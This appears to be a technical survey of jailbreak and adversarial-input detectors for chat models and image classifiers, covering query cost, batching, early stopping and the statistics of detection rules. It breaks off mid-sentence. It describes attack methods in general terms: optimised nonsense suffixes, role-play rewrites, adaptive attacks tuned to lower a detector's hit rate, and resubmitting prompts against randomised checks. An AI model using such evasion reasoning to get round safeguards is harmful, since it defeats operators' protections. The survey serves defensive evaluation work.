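# Query cost and robustness in the detection of adversarial inputs

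## What a detector does and why it queries the model

An adversarial input is an image, prompt or file crafted to make a machine-learning model misbehave. A detector is a program that protects a model, called the target model, by deciding whether to flag each incoming input as adversarial. Many detectors decide by running the target model again, on the input itself or on altered copies of it. Each of these extra runs is called a query. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) describes a detector for chat models that makes up to 110 queries for a single prompt. Other detectors make no queries and instead use information from the target model's normal run on the input.

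### An altered panda and a jailbreak

The standard image example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. The attacker works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel value would push the classifier towards error, then shifts each value by the same tiny amount in whichever direction does so. The shift was about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence (OpenAI, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, 2017). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already found that hardly perceptible changes could cause such errors, and that the same altered image could fool a second network trained on different data (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*,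 2013).

Misbehaviour in a chat model usually means answering a harmful request that developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak prompt is a version of such a request that gets the answer anyway. For example, a model may refuse to give instructions for building a weapon. The attacker then appends a string of apparently random characters, found by long trial and error, and the model starts its reply with "Sure" and complies. Unlike in the panda example, the change doesn't have to be small. The attacker can rewrite the whole request as a scene from a novel, and the attack still succeeds if the reply contains the instructions.

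### Detecting an input and making the model robust

One response is to make the model itself robust, so that the crafted input no longer works. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data with their correct labels. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the network's error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the retrained network remained highly confident in the mistakes it still made.

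A detector leaves the target model unchanged and can reject an input without working out the correct label. Even so, Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for small changes to an input, robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. A detector is robust to changes of size up to ε if it accepts and correctly labels the original image and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version. Tramèr builds from such a detector a classifier that is robust to changes of size up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. The original is within this radius, so there is always an accepted image to find. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct.

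The construction also works in reverse, turning a robust classifier into a robust detector. Neither version is practical, because searching a whole neighbourhood of a neural network's inputs is intractable. Tramèr instead uses the result to check whether detection claims are plausible, reasoning that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. He examined 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The theorem requires a bound on the size of the change to the input, and there is no agreed bound for jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't apply to them directly. It is still a good reason to be wary of very high detection figures.

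### Detection rate, false alarms and attack success

Most detectors compute a score and flag the input if the score passes a threshold. To illustrate how researchers grade detectors, suppose an attack makes 100 attempts on an undefended chat model and 80 of them get the forbidden output. A tester then runs the detector on those 80 prompts and 200 benign ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
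| Jailbreak prompts that had worked | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Benign prompts | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs flagged, here 10 of 200, or 5%. The attack success rate is the share of all attempts, including those the model refused unaided, that get the forbidden output. The defence lowers it from 80% to 20%, since 20 of the original 100 attempts still succeed.

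An attack's success rate depends on the model's own refusals as well as the detector, so it can be a misleading measure of the detector. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, ran the same attack against two open-weight chat models protected by the same detector. The detection rates were similar, at 65% on Vicuna-13B and 68% on Llama 2, but the attack succeeded in 26% of attempts on Vicuna-13B and 10% on Llama 2. The gap comes from the models themselves, since without the detector the attack succeeded 75% of the time on Vicuna-13B and 31% on Llama 2.

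A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since moving the threshold changes both. Hu and colleagues ran the detector on benign prompts and chose a threshold that kept false alarms under a set ceiling. On the smaller Vicuna-7B, raising the ceiling from 1% to 5% increased the detection rate from 53.6% to 74.3%. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a busy service. If one prompt in a thousand is adversarial, the detector in the table flags about fifty benign prompts per thousand and, on average, less than one adversarial prompt.

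### What a model computes, and who can see it

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network is a forward pass. It takes in the text so far and produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score for how well that token would come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

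p_j = exp(l_j) / Σ_k exp(l_k)

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The system then picks a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes, one over the prompt and one for each further token. An image classifier needs only one pass, which yields a logit for every class, so a query can mean one forward pass or several hundred.

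Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. White-box access means knowing the model's weights and gradients. A gradient shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, which is the information the panda attack needs. Black-box access means seeing only outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access further, according to whether the attacker receives logits or only the finished text. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute (2025), uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge between white-box and black-box.

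A defender may also need access to the model's weights, because some detectors inject noise inside the network. Hu and colleagues say that their method suits a closed model only when deployed by the model's developer.

### Why run the model again

The main argument for extra queries is that crafted inputs may be fragile. Lin and colleagues infer this from how attackers produce jailbreak prompts. An attacker starts with a request the model refuses and revises it repeatedly until the model complies. Nasr and colleagues report that one widely used attack runs 500 rounds of 512 attacker queries each to tune a suffix of only 20 tokens. If success takes that much searching, working prompts are probably rare and surrounded by similar versions that the model refuses. A small change to a working prompt should then make the model refuse it, while a benign prompt has no refused versions close to it.

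Long searches show that working prompts are rare, but these prompts can still occupy regions wide enough to absorb some noise. Lin and colleagues tested the inference by adding noise to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. They varied the noise strength from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05, roughly 1,200 settings. At least one setting restored a refusal for every jailbreak prompt they sampled, while no setting caused a refusal for benign prompts.

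Their finished detector, which tries far fewer settings, separates benign from adversarial prompts less cleanly. It raised false alarms on up to 2% of benign prompts and missed about a third to a half of the prompts from the strongest attack they used, but it caught at least 99% of the prompts with optimised nonsense suffixes. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also describes such attacks as especially fragile. How fragile a prompt is therefore seems to depend on how the attacker made it.

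One disturbed copy is seldom enough. In the noise experiments, strengths that restored a refusal alternated unpredictably with strengths that changed nothing, and very strong noise turned the reply into gibberish whether the prompt was benign or not. The detector therefore has to try several disturbances, up to a query budget, the largest number of queries it may make for one input. The exhaustive search took about an hour per prompt on one graphics card, which is too slow for a live service.

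Another reason to repeat a query is that the model picks its tokens at random. Hu and colleagues point out that it may therefore refuse a malicious prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Repeated replies let the detector estimate how often the model refuses.

A detector that queries the model several times needs a rule for combining the results. A majority rule flags the input when most results look suspicious, while an any-hit rule flags it when at least one does. Lin and colleagues' detector uses an any-hit rule, classifying a prompt as a jailbreak if any query within the budget produces a refusal.

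Candogan and colleagues' detector needs no altered copies or repeated replies. They noticed that after a benign prompt the model usually has one or two likely first tokens, whereas after a jailbreak prompt the probability spreads over more candidates. Their detector passes the 50 highest logits at each of the first five positions of the reply to a small classifier. The classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks, so its performance on unfamiliar attacks needs separate testing. A detector that looks for restored refusals depends instead on the target model's safety training, because the noise can't restore refusals if the model hardly ever refuses anything.

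### Known attacks and adaptive ones

Researchers mostly test these detectors on prompts from a handful of published attacks. Token-level attacks alter individual tokens and tend to leave visible gibberish. Prompt-level attacks rewrite the request in readable language. Five names recur:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient): token-level, white-box.
- AutoDAN: prompt-level, gray-box, since it uses the target model's probabilities for a chosen reply.
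- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement): prompt-level, black-box.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning): prompt-level, black-box.
- AutoDAN-Turbo: prompt-level, and apparently black-box, since Lin and colleagues' tests include its prompts against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, whose weights are closed.

A fixed attack set is a set of prompts that researchers generate without regard to the detector under test. All the detection rates given so far come from such sets, and they probably overstate how well detectors that rely on fragility work. The attack stopped searching as soon as a prompt worked on the undefended model, so it didn't select for prompts that also survive noise. An attacker who knows about the noise can keep searching until the disturbed copies work too. An attack designed or tuned against the detector under test is called an adaptive attack.

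The effect of adapting an attack to a detector varies a good deal, even within one paper. Hu and colleagues' detector caught 69.4% of ordinary PAIR prompts on Vicuna-7B and 35.6% after they adapted PAIR to it. Adapting GCG hardly changed the detection rate, which went from 89.2% to 88.0%. The GCG result could mean that the detector is robust to that kind of attack or that the adaptation was weak, and we can't tell which from the detection rates alone.

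Results from other defences also give reason for suspicion. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of varied design and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had found rates near zero. OpenAI similarly warned in 2017 that an image defence may block one kind of attack but leave another opening for someone who knows how it works.

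The operator of a querying detector pays for extra model runs on every input, and nearly all of those inputs are benign. That expense is hard to justify if the detector catches more of last year's published prompts but the next attacker can tune around it. Evaluations therefore need to measure how much each extra query improves detection under adaptive attack.

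## How query cost is measured

The simplest measure of a detector's cost is the number of times it calls the target model. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) use this measure in *SMOOTHLLM* when they claim up to a 20-fold gain in robustness from "a single additional query". But a call can be a ten-token check or a thousand-token reply, so one detector can take several times as long as another that makes the same number of calls. Researchers also report tokens, arithmetic operations, seconds, memory and money, but each of these measures is incomplete too.

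### One detector in several units

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes RA-LLM, a detector for chat models. It makes up to 20 copies of a prompt, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and flags the prompt if four copies produce a refusal. Refusals usually show in the first few words, so the detector generates at most 10 tokens per copy. The table gives the cost this check adds to that of the model's normal reply.

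| Unit | Extra cost of the check |
|---|---|
| Calls | up to 20 |
| Generated tokens | up to 200 |
| Tokens processed, prompts and replies together | up to about 516 |
| Seconds on attack prompts, stopping early | 3.93 (19% of a normal reply) |
| Seconds on attack prompts, all 20 copies | 9.26 (44% of a normal reply) |
| Money at GPT-4 prices, all 20 copies | 125% of the undefended call |
| Money at GPT-3.5 Turbo prices, all 20 copies | 150% of the undefended call |

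The times come from 150 attack prompts on Vicuna-7B, where a normal reply took 21 seconds and could run to 1,000 tokens. The token and money rows assume a 23-token prompt and a 275-token reply, at the prices of the time. The times therefore describe a different workload from the token and money rows, but someone could quote either "under 20%" or "150%" as the overhead of the same detector.

A count of generated tokens hides the cost of reading the prompt again for every copy. Cao and colleagues include that cost in their formula for money:

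extra cost / normal cost = n[(1 − p)·L_in·c_in + T·c_out] / (L_in·c_in + L_out·c_out)

Here n is the number of copies, p is the share of tokens deleted, and T is the limit on generated tokens per copy. L_in and L_out are the lengths of the prompt and the normal reply, and c_in and c_out are the prices per token. With the 23-token prompt and GPT-4 prices, the ratio is 1.25. With a 2,000-token prompt and everything else unchanged, it is about 11, because the operator pays for 28,000 extra prompt tokens. Role-play jailbreaks and questions about documents are often long, so the 1.25 figure applies only to short prompts.

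The number of arithmetic operations in a query doesn't depend on prices or hardware. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with seven billion parameters does about 14 billion per token. The count is a poor guide to speed, however, because the hardware can process a prompt's tokens together but has to generate a reply one token at a time. Processing 500 prompt tokens usually takes far less time than generating 500 tokens.

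Operation counts include work that a query count misses. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes an image detector that takes its features from the classifier's own network. The detector compares the image's neighbours in that feature space with its neighbours in a second, coarsely rounded version of the images. This takes four approximate calculations of a distance that is intractable to compute exactly. If the operator saves the features from the classifier's normal run, the detector makes no extra queries, but it must still make this comparison for each image.

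Users notice delay, but times in seconds are hard to compare across papers. For example, LLM Self Defense prompts a model to judge whether its own reply is harmful. Cao and colleagues found that it added 49 seconds per prompt, while Candogan and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds in total. The two groups used different graphics cards, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly 40-fold gap. A more likely reason is that the models in the slower test often did not follow the yes-or-no format and generated longer answers.

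Added time is also hard to compare across tests when expressed as a percentage of normal reply time, because normal reply times differ. RA-LLM added 3.93 seconds on Vicuna-7B, which was 19% of a normal reply time of 21 seconds. On the same kind of model, Hu and colleagues' detector, Gradient Cuff, added 4.18 seconds, which was more than 1,000% of a normal reply time of 0.41 seconds.

Running time also differs from added delay. Chat services usually show a reply as the model generates it, so if a nine-second check has to finish first, the user sees a blank screen for nine seconds, even if the full reply takes 21 seconds to generate. An operator can shorten the wait by generating the reply during the check and holding it back until the check finishes. This doesn't reduce the computation, and the reply is wasted if the detector flags the prompt.

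Memory is a separate limit. On Vicuna-7B, Gradient Cuff raised peak graphics memory use from 26.1 to 42.4 gigabytes, so the defended model in that configuration no longer fits on a 40-gigabyte card.

### Ten calls in four seconds or twenty

Candogan and colleagues report "forward passes" and seconds for their detector, Single Pass Detection (SPD), and several others. The figures below are for Llama 2 on one A100 graphics card. The last column gives seconds per reported pass.

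| Detector | Reported passes | Seconds | Seconds per reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity filter | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| LLM Self Defense | 2 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| RA-LLM | 10.25 | 4.12 | 0.40 |
| SmoothLLM | 10 | 19.71 | 1.97 |
| SmoothLLM with a guard model | 20 | 39.1 | 1.96 |

SmoothLLM and RA-LLM make almost the same number of calls, but SmoothLLM takes nearly five times as long, probably because its replies are longer. RA-LLM stops each reply after about 10 tokens. SmoothLLM changes random characters in each copy of the prompt, takes a majority vote on the replies, and sends the user one that agrees with the vote. Any reply might be the one the user sees, so SmoothLLM needs them all in full. Candogan and colleagues don't give the limit on reply length, so this explanation is based on how the methods work, not on a direct comparison.

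These "passes" are calls to the model, and most calls take many forward passes, one for each generated token. At ten tokens per call, RA-LLM's 10.25 calls take as many as 102 forward passes. If SmoothLLM's replies averaged 100 tokens, its ten calls would take 1,000.

SPD's "single pass" is also one call to the model rather than one forward pass. The call covers the first five positions of the reply, which takes five forward passes, one over the prompt and four more. For closed models that reveal only the five most likely tokens at each position, Candogan and colleagues read 25 positions instead, which takes 25 forward passes.

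The perplexity filter, which scores how improbable the prompt's wording is, can work in one pass, because a single run over the prompt gives the probability of every token. It still took longer than SPD. When runtimes are fractions of a second, differences in software probably affect them as much as the number of passes does.

Still, there is a good argument that SPD adds almost no overhead, because its five tokens are the start of the reply that a benign user would get anyway. If the operator keeps them and lets the model continue, the extra work is running a small classifier, and the extra delay is the time taken to generate a few tokens. If the detector instead runs as a separate service and discards the tokens, the operator has to process the prompt twice.

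On these figures, SPD is 86 times faster than SmoothLLM, taking 0.23 seconds against 19.7. But SmoothLLM's time includes generating a reply, while SPD's covers only the verdict. SmoothLLM's time per call suggests that a reply takes about two seconds. Adding that to SPD's time for a prompt that gets an answer would make SPD about nine times faster.

### Batching

A graphics card can run several queries at once, which is called batching. When a model generates text for a single query, the card spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. With ten queries in a batch, the card can fetch the weights once for each step and use them for all ten. The batch then takes much less than ten times as long as a single query, provided the card has enough arithmetic capacity and memory.

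Hu and colleagues timed their detector, Gradient Cuff, on Llama 2, averaging ten runs on one prompt. An undefended reply took 0.42 seconds. The detector's first stage, which asks for ten replies to the unaltered prompt, took 0.97 seconds. That is 2.3 times as long for ten times the queries, though they report it as an increase of 1.3 times because they count only the added time. All 110 queries took 11.2 times as long as an undefended reply, about a tenth of the time they would take one after another.

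Batching and reply length can affect running time more than the number of queries does. Hu and colleagues also timed SmoothLLM with 110 altered copies of each prompt, and it took 4.24 seconds on Vicuna-7B. That is about a fifth of the time Candogan and colleagues report for ten copies on Llama 2, a model of the same size.

These savings depend on the card having spare capacity. A busy server already batches requests from different users, so a detector's queries take places that other users' requests could have filled. The relevant measure is then throughput, the number of requests the server completes in a given time. Suppose a fully loaded server can produce 1,100 short replies a minute. If every user message needs one reply and ten detector queries of the same length, the server can handle only 100 messages a minute. The detector has cut capacity by a factor of 11, however fast it runs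 on an idle machine. Users also wait longer as requests queue. Queries that stop after a few tokens use less capacity, but they still take some away from users' requests.

Batching queries limits the savings from stopping early. A detector that sends 50 queries together reaches a verdict quickly but makes all 50 queries, even if the first would have been enough. A detector that sends them in sequence can stop at the first hit, but an input that never produces a hit requires 50 consecutive calls. Small batches are a compromise, and a report should give the batch size because it affects both the delay and the number of queries made.

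### Worst case, average and early stopping

The query budget is the maximum number of queries the detector can make for one input. The average can be much lower if the detector stops early, but this depends on which inputs it can stop early on.

Lin and colleagues' detector stops searching at the first disturbance that restores a refusal. It needed an average of 18 queries on Qwen2.5, 10.5 on Vicuna and 2.65 on Llama 2 to reach its final detection rate on attack prompts. The detector accepts a prompt only after the whole query budget has failed to produce a refusal, so every benign prompt it correctly accepts uses the maximum number of queries.

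Suppose the budget is 50 queries, the detector finds every attack after 18 on average, and there are no false alarms. If a share a of the inputs are attacks, the mean cost is

mean queries = 18a + 50(1 − a)

With attacks at 1% of traffic this gives 0.18 + 49.5, or about 49.7 queries per input. Early stopping has saved less than 1%.

| Attacks as a share of traffic | Mean queries per input |
|---|---|
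| 1% | 49.7 |
| 10% | 46.8 |
| 50% | 34.0 |
| 100% | 18.0 |

Early stopping would halve the mean number of queries only if attacks made up at least 78% of traffic. Missed attacks use the full query budget, as benign prompts do, so a detector that misses more attacks uses slightly more queries on average. If it missed half the attacks in the 1% case, the mean would rise to 49.8 queries. Ordinary users wait longest, while an attacker whose prompt is caught is refused relatively quickly.

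A detector that flags a prompt after a set number of hits, such as a majority, can sometimes clear a benign prompt early, but this saves few calls. RA-LLM needs four refusals out of 20 copies to flag a prompt. If the first 17 produce none, the last three can't change the result, so the detector skips them. A benign prompt therefore needs at least 17 calls, while an attack can be flagged after four. The timings suggest that attack prompts on Vicuna-7B needed 8 or 9 copies on average. If each copy of a benign prompt takes as long to check, the prompt would take at least 7.9 seconds, twice the 3.93 seconds of extra time that Cao and colleagues report.

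The average of 10.25 calls in the comparison by Candogan and colleagues has the same weakness. It comes from ten prompts in each of two attack datasets and two benign ones, so half the inputs were attacks. RA-LLM also raised false alarms on 24% of one benign set and 55% of the other, and its checks on those prompts could stop early too, which lowered the average. On a service with few attacks and few false alarms, the average would be at least 17 calls, or about 7 seconds at the measured 0.40 seconds per call.

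Gradient Cuff's early exit helps benign users even less. Its first stage rejects a prompt if the model refuses it in more than half of ten replies, and only those rejected prompts avoid the other 100 queries. Benign prompts normally go through both stages, as do the jailbreak prompts that work most reliably. The relevant figure for ordinary users is therefore 11.2 times the running time, not 2.3.

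### One-off costs and second models

Some detectors need a lot of computation to prepare, which isn't counted in the query cost per input. Lin and colleagues speed up their search with "anchor tokens", a few vocabulary entries chosen because a disturbance towards them is especially likely to restore a refusal. They found these tokens by running the hour-long exhaustive search on each of 30 prompts. Those 30 hours add about 0.1 seconds per input if the detector checks a million inputs, and about 11 seconds if it checks 10,000.

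The operator has to repeat such work when the model changes, though perhaps not every time. Anchor tokens from Qwen2.5-7B still gave an 87% defence success rate on the newer Qwen3-8B. Lin and colleagues think this is because the two models belong to the same family and have similar tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

Calibration, which means choosing the threshold, also takes queries. Hu and colleagues calibrate Gradient Cuff on benign prompts, and using 1,000 prompts could take 110,000 queries. If the operator has saved the scores, changing the false-alarm ceiling later takes almost no additional queries.

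For SPD, training the classifier takes at most a couple of seconds. Collecting successful attacks to train it on takes more work, because the defender has to run the attack algorithms. Candogan and colleagues reduced this work by attaching the same GCG suffix to several harmful requests, which gave them 2,042 attack prompts from 551 suffixes. In their tests on Llama 2, one example of each attack type was enough to detect 96.6% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. On Vicuna, one example of each type detected 76.3% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 23.1%, and even with 200 of each the false alarm rate was 11.8%. Preparation can therefore take much more work for one model than for another.

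Many detectors also call a second model, which a count of queries to the target misses. In the comparison by Candogan and colleagues, one version of SmoothLLM uses Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, to judge each of the ten replies. They count these judgements as passes, which brings the total to 20, whereas a count of queries to the target alone would still be ten. The judgements also double the time to 39 seconds. The second model needs memory too. At the usual 16-bit precision, a model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes for its weights alone.

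The gap is even wider for the version of the detector that Lin and colleagues offer for closed models. It searches for disturbances on an open model, converts them into altered prompts and sends those to the closed model. If it sends a single altered prompt, the closed model receives one query however long the search took. A stronger version keeps searching after its first success and sends several candidates, which increases the number of queries to both models. An operator might reasonably prefer calls to a small open model over calls to an expensive closed one, but readers can judge that choice only if a report gives both counts.

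### What a cost report should state

- Calls to the target model and to any other model, with the tokens read and generated in each call.
- The worst case and the average, with separate averages for benign inputs and attacks, and the share of attacks behind any combined figure.
- Seconds added before a benign user sees the first word, alongside the time for an undefended reply, the hardware, the batch size and the limit on reply length.
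- Requests per minute on a fully loaded server, with and without the detector.
- Peak memory, including any second model.
- The cost of training, calibration and other preparation, and which changes to the model would require repeating it.
- The detection and false-alarm rates at the same settings as the cost figures.

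## What theory says extra queries can buy

The simplest way to study extra queries is to treat each one as a random yes-or-no signal. A disturbed copy of a prompt either produces a refusal or doesn't, and the detector counts each refusal as a hit. Every prompt has some true hit rate p, which depends on the model and on how the detector disturbs its copies. The detector can't observe p and has to estimate it from N queries. If the queries are independent, the chance of exactly t hits is

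C(N, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(N − t)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t queries out of N. Adding up these chances over every count that triggers a flag gives the chance that the detector flags the prompt.

### Majority rule

A majority rule flags the prompt when more than half of the queries are hits. The table shows how often this happens.

| True hit rate p | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
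|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% | 76% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Extra queries clearly help when p is above one half. When p is 0.3, they make the detector worse, because the larger the sample, the more likely it is that most copies don't produce a refusal. The middle row stays below 50% because a tie counts as a pass.

A larger N improves only the estimate of p. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N), so for p = 0.6 it shrinks from 15 percentage points at N = 10 to 5 at N = 100. The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between p and the threshold. Limiting misses to 1% of prompts takes about 130 queries when p is 0.6 and about 13,500 when p is 0.51.

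An adaptive attacker changes the refusal rate p itself. Gradient Cuff's first stage rejects a prompt if most of ten sampled replies are refusals. An attacker who rewords a prompt until its refusal rate falls from 60% to 30% cuts the chance of rejection at this stage from 63% to 5%. If the defender then samples 100 replies instead of ten, the chance falls almost to zero.

Lowering the threshold works better. RA-LLM flags a prompt if at least four of 20 copies are refused. Under the binomial model, this rule catches 89% of prompts with a refusal rate of p = 0.3 and flags 1.6% of benign prompts with a refusal rate of 0.05. As N grows, the defender can move the threshold closer to the benign rate without raising more false alarms, so the attacker has to lower p further to avoid detection. Once p reaches the benign rate, extra queries can't distinguish adversarial prompts from benign ones.

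Ties also matter when N is small. SmoothLLM passes on a harmful reply only if more than half of the altered copies produce one, so a tie counts in the defender's favour. If each copy has a 60% chance of defeating the attack, the defence succeeds 83% of the time with ten copies under this rule, compared with 63% if ties go to the attacker. With two copies it succeeds 84% of the time, because only one has to defeat the attack, so going from two copies to ten gains nothing in this example. The tie rule probably also contributes to the large gain that Robey and colleagues report from a single additional query.

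### Any-hit rule

If each of N independent queries produces a hit with probability p, an any-hit rule, which flags the prompt when at least one query hits, does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, p might be 10% for attack prompts and 1% for benign ones.

| Queries | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
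| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% |

Each extra query gives a benign prompt another chance to set off an alarm. With 20 queries, keeping false alarms at 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per query. Lin and colleagues' detector may achieve this, since it raised false alarms on at most 2% of benign prompts.

Requiring more than one hit is often a better way to use extra queries. With the same hit rates, a rule that requires at least three hits from 50 queries has a detection rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. It uses two and a half times as many queries as the any-hit rule at 20 queries but produces about a thirteenth as many false alarms.

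An any-hit rule forces the attacker to bring the hit rate p close to zero. A prompt needs a hit rate of about 3.4% to get past 20 queries half the time, and about 0.7% to get past 100. But the attacker can also resubmit the same prompt. If the detector draws fresh disturbances each time, a prompt that it catches 88% of the time gets through after about eight attempts on average. The detection rate for a single submission therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying, unless the operator watches for repeats.

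### Correlated queries

These figures assume that all attack prompts have the same hit rate. Suppose instead that one attack prompt in ten produces a hit on every query and the other nine never do. The average hit rate is still 10%, but the any-hit rule catches 10% of attacks however many queries it makes, because every query on the same prompt gives the same result.

Real prompts probably fall between these extremes. In a common statistical model, p varies from prompt to prompt according to a beta distribution. If the average hit rate is 10% and the correlation between two queries on the same prompt is 0.2, the any-hit rule catches 54% of attacks with 20 queries and 75% with 100. If the queries were independent, it would catch 88% and almost 100%. Correlation also lowers the false alarm rate at 20 queries, from 18% to about 7%.

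Copies that share most of their text are likely to give correlated results. For example, a jailbreak that presents its request as a scene from a novel keeps its meaning when a few characters change, so its copies tend to succeed or fail together. A tester therefore can't calculate the detection rate at N = 100 from the average hit rate of single queries, and has to measure it at several values of N.

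### Stopping early with Wald's test

An any-hit detector can't clear benign prompts early. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that can stop early with either verdict, the sequential probability ratio test. It needs an assumed hit rate for attacks, p₁, and one for benign inputs, p₀. The detector keeps a running total, which it updates after every query:

- a hit adds ln(p₁/p₀)
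- a miss adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.

If a is the tolerated false-alarm rate and b the tolerated share of missed attacks, the detector flags the input when the total reaches ln((1 − b)/a) and clears it when the total falls to ln(b/(1 − a)). It makes another query while the total is between these limits.

With hit rates of 10% and 1% again, and with a = 1% and b = 10%, a hit adds 2.30 and a miss subtracts 0.095, while the limits are 4.50 and −2.29. The detector clears a prompt if its first 25 queries all miss, which happens for about 78% of benign prompts. It makes roughly 30 queries on average, whether the prompt is benign or an attack. A detector that makes a fixed number of queries would need 65 to achieve the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent queries and two known hit rates, no test with error rates as low can use fewer queries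 on average.

The 25 queries are necessary because a miss is weak evidence that a prompt is benign when attacks produce misses 90% of the time. With hit rates of 60% for attacks and 5% for benign prompts, three misses in a row would clear a prompt and two hits in a row would flag it. Making each query more informative can therefore save more queries than improving the stopping rule.

The test is reliable only if its assumed hit rates are accurate. In the 10% and 1% example, an attacker who lowers the hit rate to 4% gets past the detector about 69% of the time, and the test takes about 58 queries on average. An operator would also need to cap the number of queries, since an input can by chance stay between the limits for a long time. Gradient Cuff's early exit is much cruder than Wald's test, since it checks the count only once and can't clear a prompt.

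### The error bound behind Gradient Cuff

Gradient Cuff's second stage measures how sharply the refusal rate changes around a prompt. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss φ(x) as the chance that the model answers prompt x without refusing. The detector estimates φ(x) by f(x), the share of N replies that aren't refusals. It then shifts the embedding of every token by the same small random vector, μu, and measures f again. Repeating this for P random vectors gives an estimate of the gradient of φ:

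g = (1/P) · Σ [(f(x + μu_i) − f(x)) / μ] · u_i

Here μ is the smoothing parameter, which sets the size of the shift. The detector flags the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold. With N = P = 10, the detector needs ten replies at each of 11 points, or 110 queries. The published formula omits the division by P, but the lengths Hu and colleagues report fit the formula that includes it.

Theorem 1 in their paper bounds the distance between g and the true gradient. It assumes that the gradient itself changes at no more than a fixed rate L. In order-of-magnitude terms, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√P, and the chance of exceeding it shrinks with 1/N + 1/P. This supports making more queries, but it leaves out the constants. The proof gives the full bound:

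error ≤ √d · L · μ + r + √d · ε_f / μ

In this formula, d is the dimension of the embeddings, r covers the error from trying only P directions, and ε_f is the error in f from sampling only N replies. The models in the main tests have d = 4,096, and the detector uses μ = 0.02. The multiplier on ε_f is then 64/0.02, or 3,200, so an error of one percentage point in the refusal rate adds 32 to the bound.

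The proof finds ε_f with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of an error of ε_f or more to p(1 − p)/(N·ε_f²). For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, ten replies and 90% confidence give ε_f = 0.5. The sampling term is then 1,600, while the detection thresholds were about 429 for Llama 2 and 131 for Vicuna. Lowering the sampling term to the threshold would take about 140 replies per point on Llama 2 and about 1,500 on Vicuna, or more than 16,000 queries per Vicuna prompt. The r term is even larger, at over 5,500 for N = P = 10 and the same confidence.

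The length of the estimate g can't reach 1,600. Its maximum is about 3,200/√10, or 1,012, which occurs when the model answers the original prompt every time and refuses every disturbed copy. Hu and colleagues report a median of 1,013 for GCG prompts on Llama 2, so at least half of those prompts appear to be at the maximum. The bound allows errors larger than the whole range of the score, and a designer can't use it to decide whether N should be 10, 5 or 50.

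The detector can still work with ten replies because the sampling error depends on the prompt. If the model never refuses a benign prompt or its disturbed copies, f is always 1 and there is no sampling error. If the model instead refuses a prompt 10% of the time, both in its original form and at every nearby point, the true gradient is zero. Sampling error alone would still typically give g a length of about 136, above the Vicuna threshold. The second stage may therefore partly detect prompts that the model occasionally refuses, even where the refusal rate doesn't change sharply. That signal would be useful, but the theorem describes a different one.

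The finding that attack prompts have larger gradients than benign ones comes from experiments on existing attacks, not from the theorem. An adaptive attacker can search for prompts with smaller gradients.

### Smoothing certificates for images

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a model's output. Randomised smoothing provides one for images by limiting how far an attacker can move p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and output the class that the classifier chooses most often on the noisy copies. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p_A under the noise and every other class at most p_B. The output then stays the same for any change to the image whose length is less than

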